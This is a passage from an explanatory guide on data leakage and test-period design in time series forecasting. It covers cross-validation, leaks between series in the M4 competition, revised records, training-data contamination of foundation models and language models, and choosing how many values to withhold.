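Other input variables can leak future data even if the forecaster correctly withholds the last block of the series itself. In his doctoral thesis, *New Approaches in Time Series Forecasting* (2013), Christoph Bergmeir plots daily electricity consumption in France beside the average temperature in Paris. Consumption peaked when a severe cold wave hit central Europe in February 2012. A 28-day forecast from mid-January would probably look very accurate if the model received the actual February temperatures, which nobody had in January. A fair test would use the temperature forecasts available at the origin and, for days beyond their range, something like the seasonal average.

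A forecaster can still use the actual temperatures to test how well the model describes the link between weather and demand, provided the result is not reported as forecast accuracy.

X(T) should include the shop's own prices and promotions for the next 28 days if they are already set, but not a competitor's prices on day 1,010. Timing within a day can also matter. Hewamalage and colleagues describe a one-day-ahead model that uses summary figures for the whole current day. It cannot run until midnight, so users who work from 9am to 5pm don't receive the forecast until the day it covers has already begun.

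### How much one leak changed the measured error

Albelali and Ahmed (2025), in *Hidden Leaks in Time Series Forecasting*, measured the effect of cutting a series into windows before splitting it. They used 1,462 daily temperatures from 2013 to 2017 and an LSTM (long short-term memory) network, a neural network that carries information forward along a sequence. In the leaky version, they built windows from the full series and then divided the windows. In the clean version, they divided the series first and built windows separately inside each part.

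They ran both versions under three validation schemes. The two-way split trained on the first 80% of the data and tested on the rest. The three-way split used 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing. The third was cross-validation with ten parts, or folds. The table gives the percentage by which the leak lowered the RMSE, averaged over repeated runs.

| Days of input | Days ahead | Two-way split | Three-way split | Ten-fold cross-validation |
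|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.15% | 4.60% | 4.81% |
| 7 | 1 | 2.27% | 2.75% | 7.17% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.16% | 1.93% | 3.68% |
| 10 | 2 | −2.46% | 1.64% | 19.29% |
| 10 | 3 | 2.56% | 4.97% | 20.51% |

The results for the two-way split, which withholds the last block, hardly changed, and Albelali and Ahmed attributed its one negative figure to random variation. Little could leak, because a window for one day ahead has a single answer. Even if the forecaster cuts such windows before splitting them by date, every test answer stays on the test side. This would not be true of the shop's windows, which have 28 answers each. The small figures in the two-way column therefore do not show that the shop could safely keep the 27 windows it discards.

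The figures for cross-validation are larger but harder to interpret. Even the clean version trained on days after the ones it was tested on, so the comparison measures only the effect of overlapping windows, not the effect of training on later days. According to the methods section, the folds kept their order in time, but the discussion attributes the leakage to shuffled folds, which would produce far more overlap. The clean results also varied much more between runs. Two days ahead, their RMSE averaged 2.09 with a standard deviation of 0.47, compared with a standard deviation of 0.01 for the leaky runs. The leaky RMSE was lower at two days ahead (1.68) than at one (1.86), although temperature should get harder to forecast with distance. The experiment covers one series and one type of network, so the 20% figure is better read as a sign that the effect can be large, not as an estimate of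 its usual size.

### When ordinary cross-validation is good enough

Ordinary cross-validation routinely trains on data from after the origin, which the rule forbids, but there is good evidence that this is sometimes harmless. Bergmeir and Benítez (2012), in *On the use of cross-validation for time series predictor evaluation*, tested it on 80 artificial series and 29 real ones. They set aside the last 20% of each series to represent the unknown future. On the rest, they tuned four kinds of model, including a neural network and a linear regression, and estimated their errors with six validation schemes. They then compared each estimate with the error on the held-out data.

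The table shows how far the later RMSE exceeded the estimate, as a median over models and series. Both kinds of cross-validation used five folds.

| Series | Shuffled cross-validation | Blocked cross-validation | Last block only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, 1 to 5 relevant lags | 1.2% | 1.5% | 0.6% |
| Artificial, 10 to 30 relevant lags | 2.2% | 2.7% | 1.7% |
| Real | 6.1% | 4.6% | 6.0% |

All three schemes were slightly too optimistic, and shuffling did not make them noticeably more so. The estimates from the last block varied more from case to case because they came from only a fifth of the data. On the real series, this difference was statistically significant for the RMSE. Bergmeir and Benítez concluded that the theoretical flaws of cross-validation had no practical consequences in their study, and recommended the blocked form.

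Bergmeir, Hyndman and Koo (2018), in *A note on the validity of cross-validation*, show that ordinary cross-validation is valid for purely autoregressive models, which use only past values of the series as inputs, as long as the model's errors are uncorrelated. Suppose the model is tested on day 500. The training data still contain day 500's value as an input for predicting day 501, and the model learns from that example how one day depends on the previous one. If the errors are uncorrelated, the error on day 501 carries no information about the error on day 500, so the model gains no unfair advantage. If they are correlated, the neighbouring days do carry such information, and the estimated forecast error will be too low.

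The result therefore holds only under certain conditions. The inputs must be past values of the series, with no external variables, and the model must include enough lags to leave no pattern in its errors. The series must be stationary, meaning that its statistical properties stay the same over time. Bergmeir and Benítez discarded real series that failed a stationarity test because they expected cross-validation to do badly on them, so their results provide little evidence about demand that keeps changing. The method must also handle gaps in the data. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks, such as the LSTM, step through a series in order and generally cannot.

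Forecasters can test for correlated errors. Caceres and Hyndman document an R function that cross-validates autoregressive networks and applies the Ljung–Box test, which checks for correlation between errors at different dates. If the result is significant, the model is missing some pattern, and they advise against using the cross-validated errors. In their example, on annual counts of lynx, the p-value is 0.45, so the correlation is not significant.

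Lusompa (2025), in *A Note on the Finite Sample Bias in Time Series Cross-Validation*, argues that uncorrelated errors are not enough. Write the hidden value as μ + ε, where μ is the part that a perfect model would predict and ε is the surprise, and write m for the forecast of a model fitted without that day. The squared error is

(μ + ε − m)² = ε² + 2ε(μ − m) + (μ − m)²

The first term is the same for every model, and the last one measures how close the model is to the truth. Cross-validation ranks models correctly on average if the middle term averages zero, which requires m to be unrelated to ε. In a time series, a surprise on day 500 also affects sales on later days. Those days are in the training data, so they influence the fitted parameters and hence m. The resulting bias can differ between models and so change their ranking. Lusompa adds that the bias shrinks as the series gets longer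 and disappears when the hidden day is the last one, because the training data then contains no later days that the surprise could have affected. The note is purely theoretical and does not estimate how large the bias is in practice, so it does not contradict the small differences that Bergmeir and Benítez found.

Multi-step forecasts raise a more serious difficulty because the errors of a direct forecast 28 days ahead are normally correlated, even if the model is perfect. Bergmeir and Benítez tested only forecasts one step ahead, where a good model can have uncorrelated errors. On a random walk, the 28-day error from day 500 is the sum of the shocks on days 501 to 528, and the error from day 501 is the sum of the shocks on days 502 to 529. They share 27 of 28 shocks, so their correlation is 0.96. The shop could still use ordinary cross-validation to choose a one-day-ahead model for the recursive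 method, but the argument of Bergmeir and colleagues does not cover its direct model for h = 28.

The shop could remove the overlap by dropping every training example whose origin lies within 27 days of a hidden one. If it had hidden a random fifth of its origins, almost no training examples would remain, because the chance that a given day has no hidden origin in the 27 days on either side is about 1 in 170,000. With five unbroken blocks, it would lose at most 54 training examples per fold.

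## Which leaks remain when the last block is withheld?

The precautions so far protect the withheld block of a single series. Even when a forecaster has followed all of them, information from after T can reach the forecast through other series, the forecaster's earlier looks at the test error, later corrections to the records, or a model that another organisation trained on more recent data.

### Other series that run past the origin

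Many machine learning methods fit one model to many series at once. Suppose a retailer does this with the monthly sales of two shops. Shop A's record ends in December 2019 and Shop B's in December 2021. The retailer withholds the last 12 months of each, so the origins are December 2018 for A and December 2020 for B. Both splits are correct, but Shop B's training data include all of 2019, which is Shop A's test period. If a cold winter raised sales in both shops that year, a flexible model can learn the rise from B and apply it to A.

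Hewamalage and colleagues note that leaks between series can easily happen in the M3 and M4 competitions, whose series cover different stretches of time. The organisers withheld the last values of each series, but the same dates could still appear in the training data of other series. The products in the M5 all ended on the same day, so the M5 did not have this problem, and Hewamalage and colleagues say the same of most series in practical use.

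In the M4 competition, entrants had to forecast the next 14 days of each of 4,227 daily series, and a team from the University of Tartu exploited information that leaked between series. *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes the team's program, called the correlator. It took the last 14 known values of a series and searched all the series for another 14-day stretch that had a correlation of at least 0.9999 with them. If it found one, it rescaled the 14 days that followed the match and used them as the forecast. For the remaining series, the team used the median of the forecasts from five statistical methods.

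The competition's main score was the overall weighted average (OWA), which divides each of two error measures by the naive forecast's and averages the results. A score of 1 means a forecast did as well as the naive one, and lower is better.

| Version | OWA on all daily series |
|---|---|
| Five statistical methods only | 0.995 |
| With the correlator, as submitted | 0.930 |
| With the correlator, two bugs fixed | 0.903 |
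| With the correlator restricted to earlier dates | 0.917 |

The statistical methods barely beat the naive forecast. The corrected program found a match for 518 series, and on those its OWA was 0.092, less than a tenth of the naive forecast's error. One of the bugs had kept the submitted version from looking for matches to about half the series.

Only 26% of the matches drew on data from after the origin. When Ingel and colleagues excluded those, the score worsened from 0.903 to 0.917, so the calendar overlap explains a small part of the gain. They suspect that the rest came from faults in the data. They found 1,004 series whose ends matched a long stretch of another series, or of the same one. Some pairs had the same recorded start date but became almost identical after a shift in time, which suggests that a recorded date was wrong. They recommend that organisers publish the dates of all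 series, which the M4 organisers did only after the competition. That would let entrants exclude later data if the dates are right.

Organisers can also search for copies before they release a data set. *tsdataleaks* (Talagala, 2024) describes an R package that correlates the end of each series with every stretch of the others. On the yearly series of the first M-Competition, the package found seven matches. Three of them could have helped an entrant, because the matching series continued for long enough to cover the test period. Two of those three were exact copies and one was a rescaled copy. A match does not prove copying, because correlation ignores level and scale. Any two stretches that rise in a straight line, for example, correlate perfectly.

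A series can also leak information about the test period without being a copy of the target. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models*, report an experiment by Rodrigo and Ortiz on passenger numbers in Madrid in 2024. They trained only on bus, train and road traffic, then forecast the metro. The MAE was 439 when the training series stopped at the start of the metro's test period, and 248, or 43% lower, when they continued to the end of it. Part of the improvement could have come from having more data.

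Meyer and colleagues' own experiment helps separate the two explanations. They trained a small neural network on 484 series, including seven stock market indices, and used it to forecast the American S&P 500 index, which was not in the training data. One version's training data included the seven indices up to December 2019. The other's included them up to December 2020, which covered the crash at the start of the Covid pandemic. Up to 1 May 2020, the version with the later data had an average MAE of about 190, against 217 for the other, and did better in eight of ten runs. For the rest of the test period, the averages were 108.3 and 108.7. The extra data therefore helped only around the shock that all the markets shared. The experiment covered one dramatic event and one target, and Meyer and colleagues say the size of the effect in large models is still mostly unknown.

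The remedy is to use one calendar cut-off for every series in the training data, including any that won't be forecast. To test Shop A from December 2018, the retailer has to end both training series there, and so loses two years of Shop B's data.

### Looking at the test error more than once

The company with 60 monthly sales figures planned to use 2025 once, to measure the error of model D. Suppose the MAE comes out at 11.5 and a manager asks for something better. The team changes a setting, forecasts 2025 again, gets 9.8 and keeps the change. Both forecasts used only data up to December 2024, so no check of the code would find a leak. But the team has used 2025 to choose between two versions, so the 9.8 is a validation error, with the same kind of bias as the winning error among models A to J.

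The bias can be large if the team keeps going until it likes the result. Suppose every version has a true MAE of 10 and the same independent luck as models A to J, with a standard deviation of 2, and the manager accepts anything below 8. Each version has a 16% chance of passing, so the team needs about six attempts on average. The accepted version's measured MAE will average 6.9, although it is no better than the first version. Shared luck would usually make the gain from each attempt smaller, as it did for those ten models, but any figure the team reports under this rule will be below 8.

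The M4 study includes an example, openly presented as hindsight. The Tartu team chose the correlator's settings on the last 14 days of the training data, then tried 12 combinations of settings on the test values after the organisers released them. The best combination had an OWA of 0.848, compared with 0.903 for the original settings. Some of that gain is probably real, since the looser settings found matches for 855 series instead of 518. But 0.848 is the best of 12 results on the same data, so only a new set of series could show how much of the gain would last.

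Researchers can produce a similar bias by choosing which test sets to report. Meyer and colleagues cite Roque and others (2025), who found that 46% of the models they compared could look like the best available on four well-chosen test sets. A public test set can also become less reliable as researchers build on the ideas that scored well on it, because its values then influence later methods even when each team runs its test only once.

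Even when the last block is withheld, a team can still change its model after seeing the test result. The M5 limited this leak by using a separate block for the public leaderboard. A company team can limit it by writing down the model, its settings and the largest acceptable error before running the test, and then logging every run. Moving the split date after seeing a result also counts as a change. If the team changes anything after testing on 2025, it should report the first result too, treat 2025 as a validation year from then on, and use 2026 for the next clean test.

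### Records that changed after the origin

Databases usually hold the latest version of each figure, which may differ from the one people had at the time. Shops book returns late, branches send in missing sales, and electricity companies correct meter readings. A test on today's records gives the forecaster those corrections before they would have been available.

Here y(t, v) is the value for period t as recorded on date v. A forecaster at origin T had y(1, T) to y(T, T), while a test run today normally uses y(1, today) to y(T, today). The two sets tend to differ most in the periods closest to T, because those values had the least time to be corrected before the forecast.

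In the heater example, sales in June of year 2 were 106. Suppose one branch reported late, so the records on 30 June showed only 98. The naive forecast made that day would have been 98 for every month, and each of its six errors would have been 8 units larger.

| | Test on corrected records | Forecast as the shop could have made it |
|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast for July to December | 106 | 98 |
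| Error one month ahead | 3 | 11 |
| MAE over six months | 29.3 | 37.3 |
| MAE of the seasonal naive forecast | 7.3 | 7.3 |

The seasonal naive forecast doesn't change, because it uses figures from the year before, which the shop had already corrected. Testing on corrected records therefore favours methods that rely heavily on the latest values, which can distort the comparison between methods as well as the size of the error. The one-month-ahead result is the most misleading in this example. With corrected records, the naive forecast for July looks better than the seasonal naive forecast, which had an error of 7, but the shop would have done worse using the naive forecast.

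The remedy is to keep every version of each figure, with the date it was recorded. *TS-Arena* (2026) describes a public platform for testing forecasts of electricity data that keeps such an archive. The platform can rebuild what was known at any past moment, without later corrections, but only for values it was already collecting then. A shop that has overwritten its old figures can't recover them, but it can start saving a copy at the end of every month. In the meantime, it can lower the last month's sales by the size of a typical late report and see how much the test result changes.

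Text has the same problem, because websites edit old pages. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces TimesX, a test dataset that combines 190 series with descriptions of related news events. Its software accepts an edited page only if the original appeared within the permitted dates and its content is still available. In a manual check of 50 samples, 94% had the correct date, 4% had a date that was too late and 2% had one that was too early. A date that is too early can give the forecaster news that had not yet been published, while one that is too late only withholds news for longer than necessary.

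### Models trained on data from after the origin

Some forecasters no longer fit a model to their own data. They use a time series foundation model, a large neural network that has been trained on a huge collection of series and can forecast a new one directly. Others ask a large language model (LLM) to continue the past values. In the notation ŷ(T+h) = g(X(T), θ), the forecaster controls X(T), but someone else chose the parameters θ, perhaps using data from after T. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) calls this parametric leakage, and distinguishes it from feature leakage, where the inputs contain future information.

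Withholding the last block cannot prevent parametric leakage, because the model's own training data may extend into the test period. Suppose the company with 60 months of sales tests a language model on 2025 from an origin in December 2024, and the model's training data run to June 2025. Those data are unlikely to include the company's private sales figures, but they may well include news, weather reports and retail statistics for the first half of the test year. To avoid this, the company has to move the origin to June 2025, which leaves it with actual values for only the first 6 of the 12 lead times it needs.

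Public data sets carry a more direct risk, since the training corpus may include the test values. Meyer and colleagues traced 401 data sets through 22 published foundation models and found that only 6% had never appeared in any model's training or fine-tuning data. Comparing names can miss an overlap. One well-known set of electricity readings appears under three names in different collections, and Elecdemand is part of a larger Australian set with every value divided by 1,000.

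#### What happened to errors after the knowledge cut-off

Liu and colleagues used TimesX to look for the effect of training data on measured accuracy. They tested four models on 120 weekly series of Google search frequency for particular terms. Two were language models, Gemini-2.0-Flash and DeepSeek-V3, whose public knowledge cut-off was June 2024. They split the test period at that date and kept everything else the same. The other two were time series foundation models, whose published training data contained nothing that could leak in either period. The table gives each model's error divided by the seasonal naive forecast's, so 1 means equal accuracy.

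| Model | Type | Error before cut-off | Error after cut-off | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 | +15.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12.4% |
| TimesFM-2.5 | Time series model | 0.563 | 0.573 | +1.8% |
| Moirai-2.0 | Time series model | 0.691 | 0.696 | +0.7% |

The changes are calculated from the errors in the table; Liu and colleagues print 14.81% for Gemini, which doesn't match its two errors. The time series models serve as a control. Their errors should also have risen if the later period had simply been harder to forecast, but they hardly did. Gemini had the lowest error before the cut-off, but TimesFM did better after it, so a user choosing between the two from a test on the earlier period would have picked the wrong one.

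The comparison has only two language models and one kind of series. The language models also received text about events and holidays, which the time series models did not. If that text was less useful in the later period, it would produce the same pattern without any memorisation. Still, both language models got worse by a similar amount. In their main comparison, Liu and colleagues score only forecasts for periods from July 2024 on. For some newer models they had to start from January 2025, which left less test data. They plan to extend the series every three months so that later models also have a clean test period.

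#### Why a low error does not prove memorisation

A user who doesn't know a model's training data can't infer leakage from a small error alone, because some series are easy to forecast. Copying last year's heater sales gave an MAE of only 7.3, with no trained model. Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *TSFMAudit* about smooth seasonal series, on which a model can have a very low error without having trained on them.

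They therefore audit a model by training it a little further on the data set in question and recording how fast its error falls and how far its parameters move. A fast fall with little movement suggests that the parameters already contained the data set's patterns. Since an easy data set would also produce a fast fall, they compare the model with four reference models that had never trained on time series.

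The audit was tested on six foundation models and 137 data sets, using the developers' documentation to decide which data sets each model had trained on. The score was a correlation coefficient that is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect detection. The size of the error alone scored 0.044, and the full audit scored 0.125, which is better but still weak. The documentation is incomplete, so some of the labels may be wrong, which would lower the score of any method.

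Li and colleagues also ran the audit on 50 data sets that other researchers assembled after all six models were released. It raised 8 false alarms in 300 checks. They had set the threshold high to avoid flagging clean models, which partly explains the low number of false alarms. An alarm is a reason to investigate, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that a model is clean.

#### Forecasts made before the outcomes exist

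TS-Arena avoids the need to investigate leaks by collecting forecasts in advance. It began with 186 series on electricity prices, consumption and generation, and several times a day it opens a round for some of them. Each participant receives the values up to that moment and must submit a forecast before the next value appears, which leaves at most 15 minutes or an hour, depending on the series. The forecasts cover the next one or three days, and the platform scores them when the actual values arrive. No training corpus, correlated series or web page that a model might search can contain those values.

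The first published results come from a backtest on 2025 data. To prevent leaks from training, the team admitted each model only from its release date, since a model cannot have trained on data from after its release. Chronos-2, for example, entered on 17 October. The best foundation models had clearly lower errors than the seasonal naive forecast. Relative to the plain naive forecast, TiRex scored 0.682 and the seasonal naive forecast scored 0.975.

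Admitting models at different times makes their average errors harder to compare. Chronos-2's average error of 0.732 covers the last weeks of the year, while TiRex had taken part since the end of May. TS-Arena therefore ranks models by how often one beats another in rounds that both entered. On that measure Chronos-2 came first, just ahead of TiRex, but their confidence intervals overlap widely.

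With this method, TS-Arena can score its forecasts within three days, but the company would have to wait a year to score a forecast 12 months ahead. It could still register one now with almost no effort. For a test on data it already has, it should use a model whose training data ended by the origin, or one released by then if the developer doesn't publish a cut-off.

### One rule for all four leaks

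In all of these cases, the forecaster should date every input, series, revision and model, and none of the dates may be later than the origin. For the company's test from December 2024, that means recording the following dates.

| Part of the forecast | Date to record |
|---|---|
| Each input variable | The day its value became available |
| Each other series in the training data | Its last observation |
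| Each stored figure | The day that version entered the records |
| The company's own model | The latest data behind any fit or choice, including test errors that the team has seen |
| A pretrained model | The end of its training data, or its release date |

If the team adjusted model D after seeing its errors for 2025, the date for that model is December 2025, even if the team fitted the parameters only on data up to December 2024. For any part dated after the origin, the company has to find an earlier version or move the origin forward, and moving it leaves fewer months for the test.

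## How long should the test period be?

The choice of origin determines both how much data the model is fitted to and how many lead times the test covers. The company with 60 monthly sales figures withheld 12 because it needs forecasts up to 12 months ahead. Most advice on test periods also starts from the horizon, then accounts for seasonality and the length of the series.

### The horizon

In *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Athanasopoulos recommend a test set at least as long as the longest lead time the forecaster needs. A shorter test doesn't measure errors at the longest lead times, and errors at short lead times are a poor guide to them.

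*Greykite* (Hosseini, Chen and colleagues, 2022), a paper on LinkedIn's forecasting software, goes further and advises matching the test period to the horizon. A longer test period adds lead times that nobody will use. Suppose a company needs forecasts three months ahead but forecasts 12 withheld months from one origin. If its sales follow a random walk, the expected squared error of the naive forecast averages 6.5σ² over the 12 months but only 2σ² over the three it needs. The company might also reject a method that does well at three months because it does badly at twelve.

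In stock control, the horizon includes the delivery time:

H = delivery time + time between orders

The heater shop orders at the end of June and the end of December. If the supplier takes two months to deliver, June's order arrives at the end of August and December's at the end of February. The shop therefore has to plan its June order around demand through February, eight months ahead. Its six-month test would not measure forecast accuracy at lead times 7 and 8.

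The size of an order depends on total demand over the period, so the shop should also check the error in the total. The seasonal naive forecast was too low in all six test months, and its total was 44 heaters short. Another method with the same MAE of 7.3 might have been too high in some months and too low in others, leaving a much smaller error in the total.

### Whole seasons and the 20% convention

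If a test covers only part of a seasonal cycle, the result depends on which part. Suppose a café's forecasts miss by 10 sales on each weekday and by 30 on each weekend day. The MAE over whole weeks is 15.7. A ten-day test that starts on a Monday includes two weekend days and gives 14.0, while one that starts on a Friday includes four and gives 18.0. The café can avoid this problem by withholding 14 days. If it needs forecasts only ten days ahead, it can run ten-day tests from origins on different weekdays.

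For yearly patterns, Hosseini and colleagues recommend that the test periods together cover at least a year when the data are daily or less frequent. For hourly data with a short horizon, they suggest at least a month. A shop that forecasts three months ahead would need at least four tests from different origins to cover a year, because a year-long test from one origin would include lead times it doesn't need.

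Hyndman and Athanasopoulos report that forecasters typically withhold about 20% of the series, but add that the size depends on how long the series is and how far ahead the forecaster wants to look. In their own examples, they withhold about 14%. They forecast 10 quarters of Australian beer production after fitting on 64, and 42 days of the Dow Jones index after fitting on 250.

| Series | 20% of the series | Horizon |
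|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 36 months | 7 months | 18 months |
| 1,028 days | 206 days | 28 days |

The percentage doesn't depend on the horizon, so it matches in the first row only by coincidence. For the shop with 1,028 days of sales, 206 days would be far too long for a test from one origin. That length would make sense if the shop moved the origin forward one day at a time, because it leaves room for 179 complete 28-day forecasts.

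### What the M competitions withheld

Competition organisers have no single user whose horizon they could copy, so they set one test length for each frequency of data. Forecast Pro lists the lengths used in the original M-Competition. The M3, described in *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000), and the M4 kept the same lengths.

| Values withheld | M-Competition (1982) | M3 (2000) | M4 (2018) |
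|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly series | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Quarterly series | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Monthly series | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| Weekly series | none included | none included | 13 |
| Daily series | none included | none included | 14 |
| Hourly series | none included | none included | 48 |

The M3 also had a group of other series, and the organisers withheld 8 values from each. The quarterly, daily and hourly lengths in the table cover two years, two weeks and two days, which are all whole cycles. The monthly length of 18 covers a year and a half, so half of the calendar months count twice in each average.

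According to the University of Nicosia's *M3 competition* page, the M3 organisers also required at least 14 values for fitting yearly series, 16 for quarterly, 48 for monthly and 60 for other series, so that methods had enough data to develop an accurate model. The withheld values were additional, so the shortest monthly series allowed had 66 values, of which the organisers withheld 27%, and the shortest quarterly series had 24, of which they withheld a third. They therefore withheld well over 20% of some short series, but only when the minimum remained for fitting.

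A company should copy these lengths only if they match its own horizon. Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) treat the horizon and the number of evaluation rounds as separate choices in *The future of forecasting competitions*. Organisers can therefore add rounds to get more evidence without changing the horizon, and a company can do the same in its own tests.

### When the rules agree and when they conflict

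For the company with 60 months of sales and a horizon of 12, all the rules lead to a 12-month test period, which is 20% of the data, equals the horizon and covers one whole year. The remaining 48 months contain every calendar month four times and would meet the M3 minimum. If the company also keeps a validation year, it fits its candidates on 36 months, still more than the two years that Hosseini and colleagues recommend for estimating a yearly pattern.

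In SAS's forecasting software, the horizon starts at the beginning of the withheld block, so a 12-month horizon with 12 months withheld produces no forecasts beyond the last actual value. After choosing its model, the company needs to stop withholding those months before it forecasts 2026.

Now suppose a younger company has 36 months of sales, from January 2023 to December 2025, and needs forecasts 18 months ahead.

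| Months withheld | Lead times tested | Months left for fitting | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (about 20%) | 1 to 7 | 29 | No evidence on lead times 8 to 18 |
| 12 | 1 to 12 | 24 | No evidence on lead times 13 to 18 |
| 18 | 1 to 18 | 18 | Half of the calendar months appear only once in the fitting data |

A model fitted to only one December can't distinguish a yearly peak from a single good month. Eighteen months of training data also contain only six pairs of matching months for estimating yearly growth. The company has 36 months of data, six fewer than it would need to fit on two full years and test all 18 lead times.

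One solution is to withhold 18 months and use a model with fewer parameters. Instead of estimating a separate value for each calendar month, the company can describe the seasons with a single smooth wave:

S(t) = a × sin(2πt/12) + b × cos(2πt/12)

Here t is the month number, and we estimate only a and b from the data. A full monthly pattern needs 11 estimated values. Silverkite, the main algorithm in Greykite, builds its seasonal patterns from waves like this and can add shorter waves to capture more detail. A single wave would suit heater sales, which have one winter peak and one summer low, but it would miss a sharp December spike in toy sales.

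The company could instead withhold 12 months and state that it has not tested lead times 13 to 18. It might add a margin for them. If sales follow a random walk, the RMSE of the naive forecast is 22% higher at 18 months than at 12, but the company would have no measurement to check that margin against.

If the company sells several products with similar seasons, it can estimate one seasonal pattern from all of them, as long as every series ends at the same origin. Switching to quarterly totals helps less. It cuts the number of seasonal values to estimate, but 18 months of data still cover only one and a half yearly cycles.

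If the company can revise its plans after a year, withholding 12 months is probably the best compromise. If it must commit to all 18 months at once, it needs some evidence for the later months, even if only from a simple model. It can also wait until the end of June 2026, when it will have 42 months of data.

### What a longer test costs

A longer test period leaves less data for fitting, and the effect is larger for models with more parameters. Suppose that sales vary around 12 fixed monthly averages, with independent noise of variance σ². If a model estimates each average from k earlier values, its expected squared error is

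σ² × (1 + 1/k)

The noise contributes σ², which no model can avoid, and the error in the estimated average contributes σ²/k. The next table compares the tested model with the live model, which the company refits on all its data.

| Data | Months withheld | Error of the tested model | Error of the live model | Test error too high by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 months | 12 | 1.25σ² | 1.20σ² | 4% |
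| 36 months | 12 | 1.50σ² | 1.33σ² | 12.5% |
| 36 months | 18 | 1.83σ² | 1.33σ² | 37.5% |

In the last row, 12 of the 18 test months have only one earlier value to forecast from and six have two, which gives the average of 1.83σ². The test overstates the live model's error because the live model will have twice as much data.

The shortage of data can also change which model has the lower error. Suppose the true seasonal pattern differs from a single wave by 0.4σ² in mean squared terms. When both models are fitted on 18 months, the wave model has an expected squared error of about 1.6σ², compared with 1.83σ² for the monthly averages. When they are fitted on all 36 months, the wave model's error is 1.48σ² and that of the monthly averages is 1.33σ². The company would choose the wave model and then fit it on all 36 months, where the monthly averages are more accurate.

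A long test period also leaves the tested model with older data. With 18 months withheld, the tested model uses data only through June 2024, while the live model will forecast from December 2025. If demand shifted in between, the test may reflect conditions that no longer apply.

A seven-month test gives only seven errors, so a single unusual month carries a seventh of the weight in the average. Armstrong advises forecasters to collect a large sample of errors and to evaluate methods in the situations in which they will use them. With 36 months of data, these two aims conflict, because each month added to the test is taken from the data used to fit the model, which makes the tested model less like the one the company will use.

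### Choosing the split after seeing the results

Several lengths are usually defensible, so a forecaster can try a few and report the most flattering result. The table shows how much the choice of length matters for the heater data. It uses the same two forecasts as before and changes only the number of months withheld from the end of year 2.

| Months withheld | MAE of the naive forecast | MAE of the seasonal naive forecast | Seasonal naive compared with naive |
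|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0 | 8.0 | 60% higher |
| 2 | 21.5 | 9.5 | 56% lower |
| 4 | 34.5 | 8.3 | 76% lower |
| 6 | 29.3 | 7.3 | 75% lower |
| 8 | 18.8 | 6.9 | 63% lower |
| 12 | 23.8 | 6.6 | 72% lower |

Withholding four months favors the seasonal naive forecast and withholding one month favors the naive forecast, so someone could choose the test period to make either method look better.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, worked out how often a search of this kind produces false findings. They studied tests of whether adding predictors to a simple benchmark improves its forecasts. The researcher fits both models on the first part of the sample, a fraction ρ of the whole, then forecasts one observation after another and refits the models each time. This is a rolling-origin design. The test statistic is

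T(ρ) = (sum of the benchmark's squared errors − sum of the larger model's squared errors) / σ²

where the researcher estimates σ², the variance of the forecast errors, from the data. A positive value means the larger model did better. If the larger model has one extra predictor and that predictor is useless, then in large samples with constant error variance T(ρ) behaves like

√(1 − ρ) × (Z₁² − Z₂²) + ln ρ

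where Z₁ and Z₂ are independent standard normal variables. The term ln ρ is negative and represents the average cost of estimating a parameter that the model doesn't need. The rest is luck, which averages zero. At a split halfway through the sample, T(ρ) has a mean of −0.69 and a standard deviation of 1.41. With 90% of the sample used for the initial fit, these become −0.11 and 0.63. A researcher who fixes ρ in advance can calculate how large T(ρ) must be for a false positive rate of 5%.

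The calculation does not hold if the researcher tries many splits and reports the one with the smallest p-value. The table gives the share of false positives when the researcher searches all splits between 10% and 90% of the sample.

| False positive rate the researcher intends | Actual rate, one useless predictor | Actual rate, five useless predictors |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.7% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 15% | 22% |
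| 10% | 25% | 38% |

Hansen and Timmermann point out that a research community may have tried many splits even if each member tried only one, and that earlier results can influence which split the next researcher picks.

Short test periods are the most vulnerable to a search over split points. When the extra predictors are useless, the smallest p-value is most likely to come from a split between 80% and 90% of the way through the sample, and searching only that range pushes the false positive rate above 10%. In a sample of 100 observations, moving the split from the 80th to the 90th removes half of the scored forecasts, so the result can change a lot, whereas moving it from the 10th to the 20th removes only a ninth of them, so the result changes little. Trying several late splits therefore gives the researcher more nearly independent chances of a false positive.

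A useful predictor is easier to detect with an early split. Its advantage adds up over more forecasts and, relative to the noise, is proportional to √(1 − ρ), where ρ is the fraction of the sample before the split. This factor is 0.95 for a split at 10% of the sample and 0.32 for one at 90%. Many researchers instead split late to keep a large estimation period. Hansen and Timmermann quote Stock and Watson's textbook advice to "pick a date near the end of the sample". This is harmless if the researcher picks one date and keeps it, although the test will be weak.

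Their remedy is to compute a p-value at every split in the range and compare the smallest with a stricter threshold. For an overall false positive rate of 5%, the smallest p-value must be below 1.3% with one extra predictor, or 1.1% with two.

They applied this to monthly returns on the S&P 500 index from 1926 to 2010. One model used the default spread, the gap in yield between lower-rated and top-rated corporate bonds. It beat a constant forecast at conventional significance levels only if the evaluation began between the early 1950s and the early 1970s. Its smallest p-value was 3.4%, which rose to more than 10% after the correction, so the result was no longer significant. A model based on the dividend yield had a smallest p-value below 0.1% and remained significant after the correction.

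These rates come from large samples of one-step and multi-step forecasts with continual refitting, so they don't apply directly to a fixed-origin test with 12 errors. The company has too little data for the corrected test anyway. It can make its test period as long as its forecast horizon, and record that length, the model and the settings before the test. Armstrong recommends setting the criteria in advance, and Makridakis and colleagues want competition organisers to state their objectives and hypotheses beforehand, so that nobody invents an explanation to fit the results.

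### Searching over the estimation window

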